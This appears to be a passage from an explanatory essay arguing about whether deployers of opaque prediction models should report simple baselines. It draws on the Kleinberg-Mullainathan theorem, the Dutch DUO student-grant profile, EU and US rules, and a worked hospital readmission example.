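*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves that any simple rule can be improved to raise both the average quality of the people it selects (efficiency) and the share of them who come from a disadvantaged group (equity).

Suppose a college has 400 places and 2,000 applicants, half from an advantaged group A and half from a disadvantaged group D. For simplicity, assume that students succeed only if they have both good grades and a good essay.

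| Applicants with... | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Good grades and a good essay | 300 | 160 |
| Good grades only | 300 | 240 |
| A good essay only | 200 | 240 |
| Neither | 200 | 360 |

The college could save time by ignoring the essays and choosing at random among the 1,000 applicants with good grades. The table compares this with three other ways to fill the places.

| Rule | Admitted students who succeed | Admitted from group D |
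|---|---|---|
| Good grades | 184 | 160 |
| Good grades, but first admit D applicants who also have a good essay | 246 | 229 |
| Good grades, but first admit A applicants | 200 | 0 |
| Good grades and a good essay, ignoring group | 400 | 139 |

A rule that admits the 160 strongest D applicants first does better than the grades-only rule in both columns. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a more complex rule can always improve on the simple one in this way. It is at least as good on both measures for any number of places, and better on both for some number.

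Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that simplification creates a reason to discriminate. Suppose that among applicants with good grades, half of group A will succeed but only 40% of group D. A college that ignores essays and cares only about success would then prefer applicants from group A. If it read the essays, knowing an applicant's group would not help it predict success. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this with a field experiment on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, perhaps because employers used race to guess who had a record.

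The proofs assume that group membership makes no difference to quality once all the other facts are known, and that group A is increasingly over-represented as quality rises. They also assume that the rule puts people into categories and scores each category by its true average. These conditions are hard to meet in criminal justice, where arrests are a biased measure of crime.

The theorem also doesn't show that a hospital or court would become fairer by replacing a short rule with boosted trees. The improved rule in the example uses group membership, which the law may forbid if the groups are racial. If the essays are read but group is ignored, the number of successful students more than doubles, but fewer people from group D are admitted than with grades alone. An opaque model that lacks a relevant fact also groups different people together, so part of the criticism applies to it.

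### The Dutch student grants

A risk profile based on three harmless-looking facts about students produced discrimination in the Netherlands. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, gives extra money to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used the profile to decide whom to investigate for claiming this money wrongly. The profile gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, in vocational education or living near their parents (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*). It scored more than 350,000 students, and DataGuidance reports that DUO selected and checked about 21,500 between 2013 and 2022, with home visits for some.

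DUO's risk profile was twice as likely to label students with a non-European migration background "high risk" as students of Dutch descent, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). One reason is that students in the first group tend to live closer to their parents after moving out. The government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation.

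Anyone could have understood this rule in a minute, yet the discrimination went unnoticed for more than ten years. The rule didn't mention migration background, so reading it couldn't reveal how differently it treated students with and without one. Measuring the difference required data on students' backgrounds, which privacy law often keeps from agencies and auditors. The auditors eventually used aggregated figures from the national statistics office. Holstege and colleagues then tested a program that needs no background data and searches for clusters of students with unusually many high-risk labels. The cluster it found contained many vocational students who lived near their parents, which fits the pattern in the official figures.

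The accounting firm PwC found that DUO had never properly justified several parts of the profile and had not maintained it well, according to a ministerial answer in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official record. A more complex model might have discriminated less or more, but nobody appears to have tested one. Still, the case shows that a short rule needs the same checks on its effects as an opaque model. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that a Dutch commission wants public services to stop using data-driven profiling altogether, whether simple or complex.

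### When a published rule invites cheating

A published rule is easy to game if people can change an input with little effort and without changing what the rule is meant to predict. A student who secretly lived at home couldn't easily change their age or type of education to avoid DUO's checks, but could register at a friend's address farther from home.

Suppose 3,000 of 100,000 students are cheating. A secret profile flags 10,000 students, of whom 900 are cheating, while checking 10,000 at random would catch only about 300. If the agency publishes the profile and 600 of those 900 change their registered address, the profile also catches only 300, and the other 600 have no chance of being caught. Random checks keep working even if everyone knows about them, and they also show how common cheating is among students the profile would never have flagged. DUO switched to a random sample in June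 2023, but because of the discrimination rather than gaming, according to Ministerie van OCW's *Kabinetsreactie onderzoek naar controleproces uitwonendenbeurs*.

Publishing a model does less harm when its inputs are hard to change. Defendants can't alter their age or erase old convictions, so the three-line rule for Broward County would be difficult to game. In lending, some changes help both sides, as when a borrower starts paying bills on time to earn points and becomes a safer customer. But moving money between accounts just before applying can raise a score without making the borrower safer. If the score jumps at the boundaries between bins, a published scorecard shows applicants exactly where a small change would raise it.

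The people who enter the data may also have reasons to cheat. Question 19 asked for an evaluator's opinion, and an evaluator who knew its weight could have raised or lowered a prisoner's score at will. Hiding the formula only partly prevents this, because people can often work out a short rule from a few results, as the prisoners did.

A developer can disclose how a model works without making it public. Washington Monthly reports that the makers of STRmix, a program for analysing DNA evidence, let defendants examine its code under a court order that restricts sharing. They claimed 54% of the American market at the time, so the policy doesn't seem to have kept them from selling it widely. A similar arrangement would have let Rodríguez's lawyers see the weight on question 19 without revealing it to every prisoner and evaluator in the state.

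## Should high-stakes deployment require a simple baseline?

None of the main EU and US rules on medical, credit and bank models requires anyone to build a simple baseline. Requiring developers to report one would usually add little work, and it would help buyers spot opaque models that do no better than a simple one. Requiring them to use the simple model whenever it performs as well is harder to defend, mainly because few studies are large enough to show that two models perform equally well.

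### Three possible duties

A duty to report requires anyone who deploys an opaque model to publish how well a simple baseline does on the same cases. A duty to justify also requires them to give reasons for choosing the opaque model. A duty to use goes furthest and forbids the opaque model if the simple baseline matches it.

In 2019 Rudin proposed the first and the last of these. The stricter proposal, a duty to use, would forbid deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performed equally well. Selling the opaque model anyway could count as false advertising. Rudin accepts that applying this rule too broadly could drive companies out of areas where machine learning would help. Since companies can't easily charge for a formula that everyone can read, Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public.

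The weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce opaque models to publish the accuracy of interpretable methods as well. Rudin expects this to make them try such methods, and do so carefully, since a poor attempt would invite criticism.

The three duties lead to different actions depending on how the comparison turns out.

| Duty | The simple model matches | The opaque model wins by more than the margin | The data can't settle it |
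|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Publish both results | Publish both results | Publish both results and the uncertainty |
| Justify | Also explain why the opaque model is still worth using | Also point to the gain | Also explain why an unproven gain is worth having |
| Use | Deploy the simple model | Deploy either | Depends on who has to prove what |

The bottom right cell matters most, because clinical studies often fall into it. The Australian readmission study was far too small to show whether LACE matched regression. If a regulator had to prove that a simple rule matched an opaque model before banning the model, the duty to use the simple rule would rarely apply. If the deployer had to prove that the opaque model was better, the duty would rule out most opaque models built on small datasets, including some that are better. Rudin puts the onus on the organisations that sell opaque models but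 doesn't say how much evidence they would need.

### What European rules ask for

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in credit, education, law enforcement and medicine. These systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must declare that level in the instructions for use, but they don't have to compare it with any baseline.

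Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, point out that the Act doesn't define "appropriate" and that no official standard, guideline or court ruling has defined it yet. In most cases providers assess their own compliance. They choose the measure, the test data and the threshold, and each choice affects whether the model passes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the technical standards now in preparation to set out procedures and leave these choices to providers.

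The Act comes closest to requiring a baseline in its documentation rules. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, providers must record their key design choices, with "the rationale and assumptions made", and explain why their performance measures suit the system. A regulator could reasonably ask a provider why it chose boosted trees over a regression, but the provider could answer, without having tested a regression, that boosted trees usually predict better.

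These requirements don't apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment and law enforcement, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it is now 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender could therefore start using an opaque model in November 2027 and keep it for years without meeting the accuracy requirement.

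EU data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes case C-203/22, in which an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision and how the company used them. It suggested telling people how much the result would have changed with different data. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides what the customer may see.

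The ruling favours simple models less than it might seem to. A lender can give the kind of explanation the court suggested even if its model is opaque, and sending customers only a scorecard may not be enough. Because the ruling concerns how the company reached its decision, a company could comply fully with a model that predicts no better than a three-item rule.

### What US rules ask for

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders that refuse credit to send an adverse-action notice with the specific main reasons. In 2022, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) circular said that lenders using complex algorithms must still give those reasons. A second circular, in 2023, dealt with lenders who tick reasons on a sample form that don't match the real ones. The CFPB has withdrawn both circulars, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* page and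 Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) show, but lenders must still give reasons. Neither the requirement nor the circulars called for a simple baseline.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 letter that had been the main guidance on models for banks. The new guidance lists "a comparison of alternative assumptions and methodologies" among the tests a bank may run, and gives benchmarking against other models as an optional way to check that a model is sound. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for not following the guidance, and they expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

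The guidance does give banks one reason to prefer simple models, because it treats complexity as a source of risk and calls for more testing of riskier models. Rule-based processes with no statistical theory behind them fall outside its definition of a model. A scorecard built by regression would still count as a model, but it should take less work to validate than an ensemble of a thousand decision trees.

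### What medical researchers have to report

TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins, Karel Moons and colleagues published in 2024, is a checklist for papers on health prediction models. Researchers who follow it explain why they chose their type of model and cite existing models for the same purpose. Readers can use PROBAST+AI, an appraisal tool from Moons and colleagues, to judge whether such a paper is likely to be biased, for example because the study had too few patients. Neither is law, and neither requires a simple baseline, so researchers who tested only a neural network could satisfy both.

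Adding a baseline requirement to TRIPOD+AI would be the easiest reform, since many medical journals already ask authors to follow its checklists. It would improve the published evidence but wouldn't affect companies that sell models without publishing studies of them.

### A precedent in discrimination law

US disparate impact law, which covers practices that look neutral but harm one group more than another, comes closest to imposing a duty to search for a better model. The plaintiff must first show that a practice, such as using a credit score, disproportionately harms a protected group. The company must then show that the practice serves a real business need. Even if it does, the company can lose if another practice, called a "less discriminatory alternative", would meet the same need with less harm.

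Suppose a lender's model rejects 30% of men and 45% of women, while a second model with an AUC within 0.005 of the first rejects 33% of men and 38% of women. The lender would struggle to argue that it needs the first model. No statute requires lenders to look for the second one, but they have a reason to, because they could lose in court if someone else finds it first.

Computers can now make this search systematic. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, describe a program that solves this problem for points scores and some other readable models:

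minimise: the gap between the two groups' rates of positive predictions

subject to: error ≤ lowest possible error + margin, and number of items ≤ limit

The program can prove that no fairer model of that kind exists within the accuracy margin. Among models whose training accuracy was within one percentage point of the best, Langlade and colleagues found some that strongly favoured a protected group and others that strongly disadvantaged it. Some of these models may be less accurate for new people, because the margin applies only to the training data.

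The same program could find the shortest score within the margin if it minimised the number of items instead of the gap. But Langlade and colleagues found that tight limits on the number of items left less room to improve fairness and could harm particular subgroups. A strict duty to use the simplest adequate model could therefore force a lender to give up a fairer one.

Short scores make some kinds of discrimination obvious. One of the paper's examples predicts that a credit card holder will default if they have more than ten points. It gives five points for a recent late payment, two for an older one, two for a high payment in one month and two for being a woman. A woman with the first three items has 11 points and is predicted to default, while a man with the same record has nine and is not. Anyone who reads the score can see this discrimination, unlike that in the Dutch student-grant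 profile.

The precedent is weaker than it was when Langlade and colleagues wrote that searching for such alternatives was "becoming a legal requirement". Regulation B had included a disparate-impact test since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. In April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removes the test and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't allow disparate-impact claims. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, which notes that courts may disagree with the CFPB's reading of the law. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement.

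Other laws still recognise disparate impact. Leung (2026), a compliance writer, lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states that apply it to lending. Congress wrote the test into federal employment law in 1991, so an agency can't repeal it there. A national lender therefore still has reason to search for alternatives, but the pressure now comes more from states and private lawsuits than from the federal credit regulator.

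### Why report a baseline?

Buyers of opaque models often can't tell whether the models are any good. Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, which gave worse warnings than NEWS. A published comparison with NEWS would have given those hospitals reason to question the index before relying on it. Requiring such comparisons would hurt only sellers whose models add little, and it would have helped the makers of eCART, whose score clearly beat NEWS.

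Rudin writes that during the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality estimates from a proprietary model by the company BreezoMeter. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while other models rated it dangerous and people found ash on their cars. The US government's free air-quality index would have been reliable. Rudin argues more broadly that the company that profits from a model usually doesn't suffer the consequences of its mistakes, so it has less reason to look for them.

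Publication alone may not change much. Evidence that a three-line rule matches COMPAS had been public for about two years when Rudin wrote that it hadn't slowed the justice system's move towards proprietary models. A court that had to give written reasons for paying for COMPAS would have found the evidence harder to ignore. This is the best argument for also requiring written justification, at least from public agencies, whose decisions people can't avoid by going to a competitor.

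### Objections

A company that has to publish a baseline has an incentive to build a weak one. Researchers have used weak baselines even without a commercial motive, as in the civil-war and aftershock studies. Rudin relies on the fear of criticism to prevent this, but critics need data, and outsiders can't get hospital or bank records. The buyer or an independent group should therefore build the baseline, and the comparison should include any published score already in use, such as NEWS, because the seller can't weaken it.

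Cost is a bigger problem for small organisations. Rudin concedes that a good interpretable model can take considerable effort to build and that many organisations have no one trained to do it. Suppose the work costs $20,000. That is ten cents per patient for a hospital group that scores 200,000 patients a year, but $10 per patient for a clinic that scores 2,000. The clinic also has too few patients to learn much from its own test. It would make more sense for the seller to pay for one large independent comparison that every small buyer could use. Small buyers would then only need to check that the model's predictions look right on their own patients. Regulators already adjust requirements to size. The US bank guidance is mostly for large banks, and the Digital Omnibus extended the AI Act's concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones.

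A permanent duty to use the simple model could lock in a worse method. Foundation models took the lead on general tabular benchmarks only in 2026, so a lender that had to adopt a scorecard in 2024 because it tied with boosted trees might now be missing a real gain. A company could address this by running the newest opaque model in the background, without acting on its predictions, and repeating the comparison every year or two. A duty to report doesn't create this problem, since the company may switch models whenever it likes. Long contracts can also lock in an opaque model, and a regular comparison would show the buyer when to leave.

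There is also no agreed definition of "simple". Rudin holds that interpretability means different things in different fields, and some models, such as a regression on a language model's embeddings, are hard to classify. If the law banned opaque models wherever a simple one performed as well, companies would stand to gain or lose millions of dollars depending on how their models were classified. A reporting rule can avoid most of this problem by naming the required comparisons, such as the score in current use, a logistic regression on the recorded facts and an additive model. Nobody then has to decide whether the deployed model is simple, because a company with a borderline model can publish the same comparisons.

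The most important objection is that people could suffer if a baseline requirement delayed or blocked a better model. At the upper threshold in the Yale comparison, a hospital with 50,000 stays a year would catch about 200 more deteriorations with eCART than with NEWS, so it would miss about 100 more during a six-month delay. Some of those missed warnings might have prevented deaths, though nobody knows how many. A requirement to use the simple model whenever it performs within a set margin of the complex one would do the most harm if that margin were wide enough to count NEWS as a match for eCART.

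A reporting duty can avoid most of this harm. The hospital can test a new model on past records, which takes weeks, and publish the comparison after deployment if the need is urgent. Opaque models can also cause harm. A hospital that replaced NEWS with the Epic index without testing it first could have lost warnings.

The objections therefore count mostly against a general duty to use the simple model. A duty to use it is easiest to defend in a case like COMPAS, where a court can jail someone partly because of a score, the defendant can't choose another court, and years of research have found no gain over a short public rule.

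### A reporting duty at one hospital

A hypothetical hospital group discharges 40,000 patients a year, and 4,800 of them return within 30 days. Its nurses have time to phone 4,000 patients after they go home. A company offers the group an opaque model that chooses which patients to phone, for $120,000 a year.

The group first sets the margin. It expects that one in ten calls to patients who would otherwise return will prevent a readmission, and that each readmission costs $15,000. Reaching one more such patient is worth $1,500 on average, so the model must reach at least 80 more of these patients a year than the best simple model to pay for itself. The group records this margin and the date before anyone runs a test.

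A hospital analyst builds the baselines, because the company would gain from weak ones. The analyst has three years of past discharges and uses the first two to build a logistic regression and an EBM. Both use only information that staff have recorded by the time a patient leaves. The third baseline is LACE, the four-item score the group already uses. The EBM does best on cases held back from the first two years, so before looking at the third year, the analyst names it as the model to beat.

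The company may tune its own model on the same two years. It then receives the third year's records without the outcomes and sends back a risk score for each patient. It doesn't have to reveal its formula, so trade secrecy doesn't prevent the test.

The group compares the 4,000 patients each model would have chosen. The company's list includes 1,310 people who returned, and the EBM's list includes 1,200. Of these, 950 are on both lists, 360 only on the company's and 250 only on the EBM's. The company's lead is 110, with a 95% interval of

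110 ± 1.96 × √(360 + 250) = 62 to 158

The opaque model is almost certainly better, but its lead may be smaller than the 80 extra patients needed to cover its price. Under a duty to report, the group publishes this result and may still buy the model. Under a duty to justify, the group can argue that the expected value of 110 more patients is $165,000, which is $45,000 more than the price. A duty to use would give no clear answer, because the group has not proved either that the simple baseline matches the model or that the model beats it by more than the margin.

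Someone independent of both the group and the company should check the work. The Federal Reserve's guidance describes such a person as an expert with enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get things changed. A statistician from another hospital could rerun the analyst's code, check that no later information has leaked into the inputs, and try to improve the EBM. A regulator could rerun a random sample of comparisons and publish the names of organisations whose baselines were much too weak.

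The published report could fit on two pages. It would list the margin, the inputs, the results for all three baselines and the company's model, and the other elements of a fair comparison, such as calibration. It would also list who built each model and who paid.

### Repeating the test

The group should repeat the comparison every year, and sooner if the company updates its model or the hospital changes how it records patients. But once nurses act on the model's list, repeating the comparison in the same way is biased against the model. If one in ten calls prevents a readmission, the 1,310 people on the company's list who would have returned become 1,179. The EBM's total falls less, from 1,200 to 1,105, because nobody phoned the 250 of them who were on its list alone. The company's lead seems to shrink from 110 to 74, below the margin, even though its model is as good as before.

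The nurses can correct for this by choosing some of the patients they call at random. Suppose the two lists share 2,800 names, and each has another 1,200 that the other doesn't. The nurses phone all 2,800 and a random half of the other 2,400, which is still 4,000 calls. They can then use the patients they didn't phone to see how often people on each list return without help. If the company's model keeps the lead it had in the first test, the group would have five or six more preventable readmissions a year this way. The group could reasonably do this one year in three instead of every year.

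### When the model is a chatbot

Nurses might instead paste each discharge summary into a chatbot and ask how likely the patient is to return. The chatbot's developer didn't build it to predict readmissions and may not know that anyone uses it that way, so it can't have published a baseline for the task.

Current rules deal with this only partly. Under the AI Act, an organisation that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on the duties of a provider. The original developer must normally help by providing information and access, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes an exception if the developer has expressly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of use could therefore leave the hospital to meet those duties without the developer's help. The US bank guidance cautions against using a model beyond its purpose but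 excludes generative AI. Bank regulators plan to request information about it, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

A reporting duty would work better if it applied to whoever uses the prediction to make decisions. The hospital group can test a chatbot in much the same way as the company's model. It fixes the wording of the question and the version of the language model, runs the third year's discharge summaries through the chatbot, and compares the resulting list with the EBM's. Testing 40,000 patients would cost $4,000 at ten cents each, the price reported for the diabetes system Cedar. The group should run some patients' summaries twice, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and repeat the test whenever the wording or the version changes. The chatbot could easily do worse than the simple model, since logistic regression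 predicted readmission far better than any language model in the 2025 intensive-care benchmark.

If the chatbot wins, the analyst should add a few facts from the summaries to the EBM and compare the two again, in case the chatbot's advantage came from the information in the notes.

A baseline requirement couldn't cover every question a doctor types into a chatbot, because a doctor asking about one unusual patient can't build a baseline first and may have no past cases to build it from. The requirement could reasonably begin when an organisation routinely uses the answers to decide who gets a call, a bed or a loan. Managers may not know this is happening, because staff can adopt a chatbot without buying anything. A hospital that provides its own chatbot could check the logs for the predictions staff request most often and test those first.
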